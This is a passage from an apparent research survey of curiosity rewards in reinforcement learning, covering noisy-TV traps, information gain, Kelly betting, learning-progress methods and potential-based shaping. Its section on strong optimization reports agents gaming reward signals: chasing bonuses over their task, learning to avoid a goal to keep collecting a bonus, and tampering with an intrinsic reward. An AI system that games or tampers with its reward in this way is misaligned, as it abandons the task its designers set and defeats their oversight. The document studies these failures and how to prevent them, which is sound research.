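Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. In play mode, it isn't told whether the alarm will ring, but the display keeps responding to button presses with digits and colours, according to a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

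Inspection is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can reproduce the display's behaviour by tossing coins. But playing does not let an agent reproduce the answer, because the alarm might still ring no matter how long it has been silent. In the worst case, the agent can only guess, with an error of one half.

The display works like a noisy TV with buttons. A reward for surprise leads the agent to play, however much it discounts the future. Empowerment, a reward for having influence over what one observes, also leads it to play, whether it discounts the future or maximises its long-run average reward. A bonus for rarely seen observations has the same effect in any run with a fixed length of at least 64 steps.

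Information gain does better here. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, and each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before. Its uncertainty is therefore 2 bits, and inspection removes 1 of them immediately. If the agent discounts the future at all, maximising information gain leads it to inspect. Without discounting, this advantage disappears because every policy gains the same total information. An agent that plays instead also eventually gains the full 2 bits, since a later alarm becomes less likely the longer the silence lasts.

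The choice of measure matters more in a separate example with 16 possible worlds, one for each setting of four unknown fair bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them, one at a time, and the agent never learns the fourth. Viteri and colleagues compare four ways of rewarding each change in the agent's beliefs. Without discounting, the total rewards are as follows.

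| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier: squared changes in the probabilities | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger: squared changes in their square roots | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute: sizes of the changes | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour the action that teaches the agent less. They still do so with any discount factor from 0.9 upwards.

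Under the absolute reward, an agent earns 1 for learning one fair bit. Half of the remaining worlds drop to zero and the other half double in probability, so the falls and the rises each add up to 0.5. Learning four bits one at a time therefore earns 4. If the agent learns all four together, the true world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 fall from 1/16 to 0, which earns only about 1.88. No single update can earn more than 2, so an agent that wants more of this reward should learn slowly.

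Information gain and the Brier reward are safe because their intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up. The expected information from a series of observations equals the agent's initial uncertainty minus its expected final uncertainty. The Brier reward works the same way, with the sum of the squared probabilities in place of uncertainty. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted totals of both rewards are always higher for strictly better evidence, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability.

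Learning progress is safe in this sense if "progress" means the total fall in uncertainty, but not if it means how far the agent's beliefs have moved. The result for compression progress is less clear. In another example, one button reveals an unknown bit about the world and another tosses a fair coin. In both cases, every later observation repeats the first. Without information about which button is which, a compressor receives the same sort of record from either, a random bit repeated for ever. Viteri and colleagues prove that for at least one way of wiring the buttons, an agent can maximise its compression progress by pressing the coin button, which reveals nothing about the world.

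One could object that a coin toss on permanent display is as much a fact about the world as anything else. The example works only because the set-up defines the coin as noise and the other bit as knowledge. But a reward that depends only on the compressor's record cannot reflect that distinction. Viteri and colleagues leave open what would happen if the compressor knew which worlds were possible.

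Even the safe rewards may not be the best ones for short tasks. Viteri and colleagues calculated ideal three-step policies for 22 small sets of worlds and tested how well the resulting evidence could reproduce the most difficult four-step record. A reward for low average reconstruction error did better than the Brier reward in 18 sets and worse in two. This is weak support because they designed the comparison after inspecting the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier.

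### Where every bit has the same value

For one kind of payoff, information gain and value of information are equal. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of even-money bets while he can still place them. Each report is correct with probability q. If he stakes a fraction f of his money on every report, the long-run growth rate of his capital, in doublings per bet, is

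$$G = q\log_2(1+f) + (1-q)\log_2(1-f)$$

The rate is highest when f = 2q − 1, and it then equals

$$G_{\max} = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

which is the number of bits that each report carries. With q = 0.9 he should stake 80 per cent of his money each time, and his capital grows by 0.53 doublings, or about 44 per cent, per bet. He would have a higher *expected* fortune if he staked everything every time, but he would almost certainly go broke.

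The reason is easiest to see with a general payoff of this form. Suppose an agent divides one unit among the possible answers to a question, and its payoff is the logarithm of the share that it put on the true one. Its best division matches its probabilities, and its expected payoff is then −H(w), where w is the answer. Therefore

$$\text{VOI} = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(w \mid x)\right] = \text{IG}$$

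If this gambler could bet at even money on which coin is in channel C, the second flip would be worth 0.21 doublings to him. It is worth nothing to the agent that has to name the coin, because that agent has only two acts and the second flip never gives it a reason to switch. The gambler can adjust his stake whenever his beliefs change. After one head he stakes 80 per cent of his money. If the second flip agrees, he raises this to about 98 per cent, and if it disagrees, he bets nothing.

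The logarithm arises because the gambler reinvests his winnings, not because he has a special attitude to money. Kelly contrasts him with a gambler who can bet only one dollar a week and cannot reinvest his winnings. This second gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and the second flip is again worthless to him. Kelly's result requires that the gambler be able to reinvest his profits and vary how much he stakes on each outcome. The simple equality also becomes more complicated if the racetrack takes a percentage.

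Kelly's first example suggests that his result does not vindicate learning progress. A gambler receives the results of baseball games between equally matched teams over an error-free wire, and doubles his money on each one. Every report is worth a full bit to him, though he learns nothing about how baseball works and gets no better at predicting the next game. He is like the agent that looks out of the window every morning. Information is useful to him only if it is about outcomes he can bet on, so he has no use for channel D unless he can bet on its coin.

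### Goals the agent cannot foresee

Most agents are not Kelly's gambler, but uncertainty about the future can make them resemble him. Suppose an agent knows that somebody will offer it a ticket that pays 1 if C's coin is heads-heavy, and that the price t is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If its probability for the heads-heavy coin is p by that time, it should buy when t is below p. Averaged over all prices, its expected profit is

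$$\int_0^p (p-t)\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

An agent that knew the price would care only about which side of it p was on. If the agent doesn't know the price, the curve has no straight stretch, so it can expect to gain from any observation that might move p. The first flip is worth 0.080, the second 0.018 and the third 0.015, so no step is worthless any more.

The value of information is only roughly proportional to information gain. In this example, a bit of information is worth about 0.15 on the first flip, 0.08 on the second and 0.12 on the third. For the two to be exactly proportional, prices near 0 and 1 would have to be much more common than prices in the middle. For instance, a price of 1 cent on a one-dollar ticket would have to be about 25 times as common as a price of 50 cents.

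If the agent expects a ticket of this kind for every possible world, the average value of its information is half the total Brier reward. This average is covered by the theorem of Viteri and colleagues, which applies to any score of the agent's final beliefs that is continuous and curves upwards everywhere, as p² does. They also prove that if one available policy yields evidence at least as good as every other, agents that maximise any such score will choose a policy with that property. So when an agent can learn everything without giving anything up, broad enough uncertainty about its goals would make it explore as well as an agent that values information for its own sake.

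A bounded learner is seldom in that position. Viteri and colleagues describe a world with two hidden bits. The agent can read only one, and the other is then lost for good. Neither choice gives better evidence than the other, and each gives exactly 1 bit of information. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent will later be offered a prize of 1 for correctly naming the first bit, and a 10 per cent chance that it will be offered the same prize for the second. Reading the first bit then raises the expected prize by 0.45, while reading the second raises it by 0.05. Uncertainty about how much will depend on an answer makes small steps of learning worthwhile, but it does not make all questions equally important. An agent that must choose between questions needs at least a rough idea of which ones are likely to matter.

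An agent that is uncertain about the distant future does have more reason to learn how the world works than to check its present state. In the town that is either wet or dry, knowing the climate helps an agent without a window whenever its first appointment falls, and on every day after that. An agent that already knows the climate learns nothing about next month from today's rain. The case for learning progress is therefore strongest for an agent that has time to learn now and will receive its goals later, such as a young animal at play. Once it has its goals, the agent has more reason to look at things it can never learn to predict.

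## Whether a limited learner can tell noise from what it could learn

In the toy example, the agent knows from the start that the coin on channel B is fair. A real learner has to find out which channels are noise. Its first observations don't help, because a prediction error looks the same whether or not more data would reduce it.

In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) built this problem into a task in which a network labels images. In one version, they gave each image a fixed random label, so a picture of a cat might count as "dog" for the whole run. In the other, they drew a new random label each time the image appeared. The network can memorise the labels only in the first version, but the two versions are indistinguishable the first time it sees an image.

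### Noise to one learner, structure to another

Suppose a channel repeats these 15 symbols for ever:

1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1

Each symbol is 1 if the symbols three and four places before it differ, and 0 if they match. A learner that remembers the last four symbols can predict every symbol, but one that remembers only the last three can predict just one in 15, the 1 that follows three 0s. For the other 14, 0 and 1 are equally likely given what it remembers, so its average surprise cannot fall below 0.93 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

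The learner with the shorter memory is right to leave this channel alone. But if its memory later improved, it would need to return to the channel, and its record of making no progress would give it no reason to. A bonus that grows back over time, like the recency bonus in Sorg's worm experiment, would help. The learner also can't confirm that the channel is noise by watching for longer, because every finite record, however random it looks, fits some rule.

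A narrow view can have the same effect as a short memory. Blad and colleagues tested agents in a chain of rooms, where each agent could see only a small area in front of it. Turning round reveals things that were not in the previous view, so a model that predicts from the current view alone keeps making errors however long it trains. A model that remembered earlier views could predict much of what the agent sees when it turns back. *Learning What Matters* (2026), a paper on robot exploration, notes that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct in theory but often overlap in practice.

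### Prediction error and the remote control

The simplest curiosity reward makes no attempt to separate them. Burda and colleagues used

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where φ encodes what the agent sees and f predicts the next encoding from the current observation x<sub>t</sub> and the action a<sub>t</sub>.

One defence is to choose an encoding that leaves the static out. A network learns "inverse dynamics features" by predicting which action the agent took between two successive observations. The encoding then keeps mainly what the agent can affect, so it should largely leave out a television that runs by itself. But in their 2018 noisy-TV test, Burda and colleagues put the agent in a 3D maze with a television it could control. This defence fails there because the picture depends on the agent's actions.

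*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a trap of this kind in an ordinary Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car around a maze and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent rewarded for prediction error learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or where the banks would be. New banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, so the agent's score went up even though it covered much less of the maze.

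This weakens the evidence from the Atari games in which curious agents outscored random players. An agent can score highly because it explored well or because a noisy TV happened to award points.

### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several models on the agent's experience and reward the agent for situations in which their predictions differ:

$$r = \text{Var}_i\left[f_i(s,a)\right]$$

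Here f<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is model i's prediction after action a in state s. The models start out different, so their predictions differ on anything they have not yet learned. On static, they should all end up predicting the average picture. Their predictions will still be wrong about every frame, but they will match, which is why *CIG* (2026) treats disagreement between the models as an approximate measure of reducible uncertainty.

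The models' estimates take time to converge, though, and until they do, the agent earns a reward for watching noise. If each model estimated the chance of heads on channel B from its own sample of ten flips, the estimates would typically be off by about 0.16, and after 100 flips each, they would still be off by about 0.05.

Models that share a weakness also agree with each other. Any number of learners with three-symbol memories would eventually agree that the repeating channel is almost random. That is correct given their memories, but together they would be no better than a single learner at discovering that a longer memory would help. The agent also has to train and run all the models, which takes a lot of computation.

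### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network with two outputs, a prediction ŝ of the next observation and an estimate σ̂² of how much that observation will vary. They subtract the expected noise from the error and average over the D parts of the observation, such as pixels:

$$r = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_j - \hat{s}_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}_j^2\right]$$

The designer sets η. On channel B, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. The correct variance is also 0.25, so if η is 1, the reward is zero.

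This worked well in their own tests. In small worlds of four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error then visited far fewer places, while theirs was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the screen with random photographs. Their agent handled this, but agents using inverse dynamics features did not, and neither did agents using random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Without the added noise, both methods did better than theirs.

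The weak point is the estimate of the noise. For each prediction, training minimises a loss of the form

$$\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\hat{\sigma}^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat{\sigma}^2$$

With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error, whatever causes the error. So if the network hasn't yet learned something predictable, it can count the resulting error as noise, and the reward may vanish before the agent has learned what it could. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may also remove error that isn't random, and that the noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where a curious agent most needs them.

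They also chose λ and η by hand and used different values in different tests. For the video games they set η to 2. This would give a reward of −0.25 per flip on channel B, so the agent would avoid the coin instead of ignoring it. In the town where it rains at random, a negative reward like this would discourage the agent from looking out of the window before it gets dressed.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

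Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, started from an ideal agent instead. It has a list of the environments it might be in and a probability for each. It seeks information gain, which for a single update is

$$r = \sum_{\nu} w'(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}$$

where w(ν) is the probability of environment ν before an observation and w′(ν) is its probability afterwards. Orseau and colleagues show that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. As *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* points out, this guarantee starts from wherever the agent has got to, so it does not cover opportunities that the agent has already lost.

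In *AIXIjs* (2017), agents with different rewards start beside a tile that produces random observations. Two agents rewarded for unpredictable observations stop exploring and watch the tile constantly, while the agent rewarded for information gain ignores it and explores normally.

The other two would remain stuck even if they got better at prediction. In the same way, an agent rewarded for surprise keeps playing with the alarm machine even when it knows the rule behind the display. The attraction comes from the reward, so it would remain however capable the agent became.

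What the ideal agent counts as noise depends on its list. Suppose its list for the repeating channel contains a fair coin, with probability 0.99, and the actual rule, with probability 0.01. After the first four symbols, each further symbol that fits the rule doubles the odds in its favour. By the 11th symbol the rule is more likely than the coin, and by the 18th the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of it. If the rule isn't on the list, the agent will always believe that the symbols come from a fair coin.

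Orseau and colleagues use a version of Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment. With that prior, an ideal agent could eventually learn any pseudo-random sequence that a program can generate. But no computer can calculate the prior exactly. A bounded learner has to use a much shorter list of possible environments, so it will mistake some learnable things for noise.

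### Learning Progress Monitoring

In Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), Hou and colleagues replace the list of possible worlds with two neural networks. The method works as follows:

1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The agent compares the prediction with what it sees and takes the logarithm of the mean squared error, ε.
2. The agent stores this error, together with the observation and action that led to it, in a short queue. The queue held 100 entries in the maze tests and 128 in the Atari tests.
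3. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the agent's experience. The second network, called the error model, trains on the queue and learns what errors the dynamics model was making before its latest update.
4. The reward is the error model's prediction minus the current error.

In symbols,

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where g is the error model, o<sub>t</sub> the observation and a<sub>t</sub> the action. If the television shows static, training doesn't change the expected error, so the two terms cancel on average. If training reduces the squared error in some corridor from 0.25 to 0.20, the agent earns about log(0.25/0.20) = 0.22 there.

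The error model predicts the error for the agent's current situation. So if the model is accurate, the agent cannot earn fake progress by turning from a moving leaf to a white wall. In an unfamiliar room, however, the error model has no relevant data. If it predicts errors as small as those in familiar rooms, the agent will at first receive a negative reward for entering.

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends only on the proportional improvement. Reducing an error from 0.00025 to 0.00020 also earns 0.22. An agent could therefore keep earning rewards by refining predictions that are already good enough for any practical purpose.

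Hou and colleagues first tested LPM on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and temporarily gave higher rewards for the random pairs. A method that rewards distance from earlier observations kept giving higher rewards for the random pairs.

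The second test was a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. One version had no noise. In another, a wall displayed random pixels. In the third, the agent's view became a random photograph when it stood idle. LPM visited the most places in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 with the pixels and 1,340 with the photographs. It averaged 1,347.6 over all three versions, 7.6 per cent more than the next best method. This implies an average of about 1,269 without noise, slightly below the best method's 1,276.

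They also tested LPM on a car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and produced a random observation. The table gives the percentage of the car's possible states that each method reached.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Novelty by distance in time | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Novelty by a learned metric | 89.2 | 32.5 |
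| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of the other six methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied widely (a standard deviation of 14.6 points, if that is what the reported margin represents).

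In the Atari tests, choosing an idle action replaced the screen with a random photograph. Hou and colleagues ran each game with and without this noise, and LPM did best in four of the six comparisons. The noise reduced LPM's score by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in UpNDown, while its score in Ms Pac-Man rose by 0.3 per cent. The method that did best on Space Invaders without noise lost its entire score when the noise was added. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million to reach comparable scores. These are good results, especially since LPM needs only one extra network.

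### What the theorem proves

The theorem that Hou and colleagues offer for their claim of a monotone relation with information gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\left[\log \text{MSE}(\theta)\right] - \log \text{MSE}(\theta_D) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{c}\,\text{IG}$$

The left-hand side is the reward. θ is a setting of the model's parameters, p(θ) is its probability before the new data, and θ<sub>D</sub> is the setting fitted to the data. MSE is the mean squared error on the new data, and c is a positive constant. The proof assumes that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through this error. If different errors also always give the data different probabilities, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

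If no setting of the parameters predicts the noisy TV's static better than any other, the agent gains no information from it and receives no reward.

When both are above zero, a larger information gain can come with a smaller reward. If c = 1 and an agent is choosing between two equally likely models, whose errors on the new data are 1 and 10,000, the reward is 4.6 and the information gain is almost 1 bit. With four equally likely models, one with an error of 1 and three with errors of 100, the reward falls to 3.5 but the gain rises to about 1.8 bits. This happens because the reward depends on how badly the rejected models do, while information gain depends mainly on how much of the initial probability they had.

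The lower bound can also be very low. For n observations with normally distributed errors, c is n/2, so with 100 observations a gain of one bit guarantees a reward of only about 0.014.

A more basic problem is that the theorem and the algorithm use different averages. The theorem averages over all the settings that the parameters might have had, while the error model averages the recent errors of a single dynamics model. The theorem therefore describes an idealised version of LPM, and the case for the actual method depends mainly on the experiments.

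Hou and colleagues offer a second theorem to show that the error model is necessary. They argue that without it, the reward could be negative even when the agent has gained information. Their proof needs parameters that fit the new data better than θ<sub>D</sub> does, but they recommend using the best-fitting parameters for θ<sub>D</sub>, and by definition no others fit better. The error model may still be useful in practice, since averaging makes a noisy reward steadier.

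### Other tests and methods from 2026

Two other papers from 2026 tested simpler measures of progress against noise, but neither included LPM in its main comparisons, so the evidence for LPM itself comes from its designers. Blad and colleagues thought LPM might help in their chain of rooms but left it out because its second network would have made the comparison less direct.

Bhaskara and Wang used a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells each displayed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the other half displayed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's model predicted the fixed patterns.

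| Reward | Average error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error minus learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise level | 1.74 |

One-step progress, a form of Schmidhuber's 1991 reward, avoided the worst effects of the trap but did worse on average than random movement. Their ranges overlap, and random movement was hard to beat because the grid had no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang blame the poor result on the reward's reliance on a single noisy sample each time.

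One method trains a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain after an update. The reward is the current error minus this prediction. The critic's estimate came within 5 per cent of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the agent's model had learned the patterns. This is encouraging for limited learners because it shows that estimating how unpredictable something is can be much easier than predicting it.

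A large current error lowers the reward in LPM but raises it in this method. On static, the two reward terms cancel in both methods.

Blad and colleagues look for progress inside the model instead. Their reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{g_i\,m_i}{s_i}\right|$$

where d is the number of parameters, g<sub>i</sub> is the change that the latest observation calls for in parameter i, m<sub>i</sub> is a running average of recent changes (called momentum), and s<sub>i</sub> adjusts for scale. On static, successive observations call for changes in different directions. These largely cancel out, so the momentum is small and so is the reward.

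They worried that the usual measures of progress can miss learning. A network's error sometimes stays level for a long time and then drops abruptly. An agent rewarded for reducing its error would get no reward during the plateau and might move on just before the drop. Their method might detect changes in the model during the plateau, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't test this.

In the labelling task with new random labels, they let the agent choose between groups of images with 0, 50, 67 and 75 per cent noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent most of its time on the noisiest group, and its errors over the whole run were 23 per cent higher than those of an agent that chose at random. An agent using their method divided its attention almost evenly between the groups and did about as well as random choice. So did an agent using a simple measure of changes in error.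 In this task, resisting noise avoided the extra errors but did not make learning faster than random choice.

In the chain of rooms, agents rewarded for errors in predicting inverse dynamics features spent too much time turning round, since each turn brought an unpredictable view. With six rooms, they did hardly better than agents without any curiosity reward. Agents given Blad and colleagues' new reward, with the same features, still solved the task.

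### Natural or engineered?

An agent that pursues only its task doesn't need any of these methods to avoid watching irrelevant static. The problem arises when a curiosity reward is added. A bounded learner may still need such a reward, for the reasons Sorg's experiments illustrate, and its designer then has to make sure it doesn't reward the learner for watching noise.

Ordinary training provides part of the solution. A model that trains on static tends to settle down because the updates from different frames cancel out, and many standard training methods already calculate momentum. But the agent can keep watching static after its model has stopped learning from it. Designers still have to connect the signal to the agent's choices, or add a noise estimate or an error model. Training or evolution might make the same connection, but none of these experiments shows this, because the designers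 supplied the reward in every case.

Even learners that are good at telling noise from what they could learn would not all ignore the same things. On the repeating channel, the learner that remembers three symbols would soon give up, while the one that remembers four would stay until it had learned the rule. Both would be following learning progress correctly. So if bounded learners converge on this form of curiosity, we should expect them to share a rule for directing attention but find different things interesting.

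## Whether a curiosity reward survives strong optimization

A curiosity reward that ignores static perfectly can still go wrong, because an agent that gets better at maximising a reward also gets better at collecting it in ways its designer did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable agents to replace a curiosity drive. The drive could instead remain but stop leading to useful exploration.

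Under strong optimization, a curiosity reward could fail in three ways. It could outweigh the task reward, so that the agent explores when it should be working. The agent could create easy learning progress for itself. Or it could tamper with whatever computes the reward.

Researchers have often seen agents pursue a bonus reward instead of their task. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) cite a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate, and a bicycle-riding robot that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. *BAMDP Shaping* reports the same kind of failure with a curiosity reward. Its agent moved along a row of eight places, with a reward at the far end and a noisy TV near the start. When the bonus for prediction error had a weight of 4 or more, the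 agent reliably ended up watching the TV, which then earned it a reward of at least 1 per step on average.

A more theoretical worry is that an agent might manufacture progress. If it could erase what it had learned from its first flip on channel C and flip again, a reward that counts only improvements would give it another 0.32 bits each time. A reward that also subtracts losses would give it nothing overall, because it would lose as much by forgetting as it gained by relearning. An agent might also space out its lessons, as in Viteri and colleagues' example of three bits learned in stages, but that result is about an ideal agent, not a trained one.

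In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents an easy way to tamper with an intrinsic reward, and nearly all of them failed at their task. The reward was not purely a curiosity reward, though, and for curiosity itself there are so far only arguments, not experiments.

### Rewards that cancel

The bicycle rode in circles because it gained by approaching the goal and lost nothing by moving away again. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can avoid this by paying only for changes in a fixed score. If φ(s) is the score, or potential, of the state s, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

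$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the score is 0 at one place and 1 at a place nearer the goal, and γ is 0.95. The agent earns 0.95 for moving to the nearer place and −1 for moving back. The second reward comes a step later, so it counts for only −0.95, and the round trip is worth nothing.

The same thing happens over the agent's whole life. Each score enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the first:

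$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\right] = -\phi(s_0)$$

If the scores do not grow without limit, every policy gets the same total bonus, because the agent cannot affect the state it starts in. The bonus therefore does not change which policy is best.

A score for physical states cannot reward learning, because an agent can learn something without moving. *BAMDP Shaping* therefore lets the score depend on the agent's whole history h, including everything it has observed:

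$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

In the earlier value decomposition's terms, the score can now reflect the value of information as well as the value of opportunity. If the score is minus the agent's uncertainty in bits and there is no discounting, the bonus equals information gain.

Suppose an agent is uncertain about one fair bit, which it can look up at any time, and γ is again 0.95. If it looks immediately, it receives a bonus of 1 and then nothing more. If it never looks, its score stays at −1 and it receives 0.05 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. The bonus therefore gives an agent that plans perfectly no reason to look, and the agent would not look if doing so used any resources and nothing else depended on the bit. But an agent that considers only its next reward would look, because it would receive 1 instead of 0.05.

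This kind of curiosity therefore influences only agents too limited to see that it makes no difference in the end. That suits a designer who wants the bonus only as a substitute for calculations that a weak planner can't do.

### Two theorems about scores for knowledge

The first theorem in *BAMDP Shaping* applies to meta-learning, where an outer training process tries out learning algorithms. The outer process receives the bonus, while the algorithms receive only the real rewards. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell prove that any bonus of the form above leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. If an algorithm's total reward with the bonus is slightly below the best possible, its total without the bonus is below the best possible by the same amount.

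They also prove the converse, that no other bonus can guarantee this in every environment. Suppose a bonus gives one action Δ more than a bonus of the right form would. One can then build an environment in which a second action earns Δ/2 more real reward than the first. The best algorithm should choose the second action, but with the bonus included, the first action's total is Δ/2 higher.

A curiosity reward that makes a perfect optimizer explore more than its task requires will sometimes lower its task reward, and one that can never lower task reward has no influence on a perfect optimizer. So if an agent still looks at channel D when looking uses up resources, its curiosity reward must be the kind that sometimes lowers task reward, however well its designer chose the weight.

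The second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent usually plays many separate episodes and looks for a policy that does well in each. The agent's knowledge carries over from one episode to the next, so the scores no longer cancel completely. Over an episode of N steps, the total bonus is

$$\gamma^N\phi(h_{\text{end}}) - \phi(h_{\text{start}})$$

A policy can therefore gain by finishing the episode with a higher score. The theorem limits this gain by requiring the score to have an upper limit and never fall during training. Such a score must level off, so for any small ε there is a point in training after which it will never rise by more than ε, and the agent can gain no more than ε by raising it. If the agent then reaches a policy that maximises the combined reward, that policy is within ε of the best one for the task.

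Each condition blocks a way of manufacturing progress. The upper limit rules out an endless supply of lessons, such as a television with infinitely many channels. Because the score never falls, an agent cannot forget something and earn a second reward for relearning it. The theorem doesn't establish how long the score takes to level off, or that the agent will ever find a good policy.

### Testing the scores

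Lidayan, Dennis and Russell first tested a bonus of this form in meta-learning. Each learned agent had ten pulls on two arms, which paid out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Early in training, the agents tried both arms too often. To correct this, the researchers set the score to the number of times an agent had pulled the first arm that paid. The outer process then found good agents sooner and still reached the best strategy.

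When the agents instead received the number of pulls directly as a reward, they never reached the best strategy. The worse arm sometimes gives a reward first by luck, and an agent that collects the bonus for every pull then has reason to stay with that arm. This experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of bonus differ, although the bonus here discouraged exploration.

The second experiment tested exploration directly. An agent could pull any of 100 levers, but only one gave a reward, worth 10. The score was the number of different levers the agent had tried, which cannot exceed 100 and never falls. Agents given a bonus based on this score tried more levers on average than agents without one, and they still learned to pull the right lever every time.

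Other agents received a bonus for varied behaviour, equal to ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. They kept switching between the right lever and others because this earned more total reward. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 per step and no bonus, while cycling through ten levers, including the right one, earns an average of only 1 per step from the task but about 23 from the bonus (using natural logarithms).

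In Mountain Car, the third test, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It loses a point for every step until it arrives, and each episode ends after 200 steps at most. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell compared three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- A reward for the current distance led the car to climb higher early in training, but it later learned to avoid the flag so that it could go on collecting the bonus.
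- A potential based on the current distance left the best policy unchanged but did not help the car learn, perhaps because the car was penalised each time it rolled back.
- A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed to reduce the effect of lucky swings, helped the car explore further and reach the flag sooner.

The greatest distance never decreases, and the width of the valley limits it, so the second theorem applies. The guarantee holds for a bonus of any size, whereas whether the plain distance reward succeeds depends on its weight.

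*BAMDP Shaping* also converts a curiosity reward for the row with the noisy TV. The resulting bonus uses two scores. The first is the error of a fixed model in each place, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has achieved so far on a fixed set of test cases. The agent's model cannot keep getting more accurate on static, so the agent cannot keep gaining from watching the television. With this bonus, the agent found the reward at the end of the row sooner than without a bonus and did not get stuck at the television.

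The second score is a form of learning progress that rewards only new records. The results are encouraging for that idea, but the designers made the exploration easy. They set the fixed model's errors by hand to 0 at the start, 1 for the next three places and 3 for the last four, so this score pointed the agent towards the reward. They also chose the test cases. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to find out for itself what it should be able to predict.

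The upper limit also means this curiosity runs out. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests changing the fixed model and the test cases regularly to prevent stagnation, but each set has to stay in place long enough for the score to level off. A permanently curious agent would keep needing new tests, and the theorem does not cover how to choose them.

### Taking the bonus back

Another approach is to let the agent collect an ordinary curiosity reward and take it back later. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay the reward as usual until the last step of an episode and then replace the final payment with

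$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

where F<sub>n</sub> is the reward at step n. The adjustment for discounting makes the repayment larger than the original reward. With γ at 0.95, an agent that earned 1 ten steps before the end has to give back 1.67. Seen from the start of the episode, the two amounts cancel exactly.

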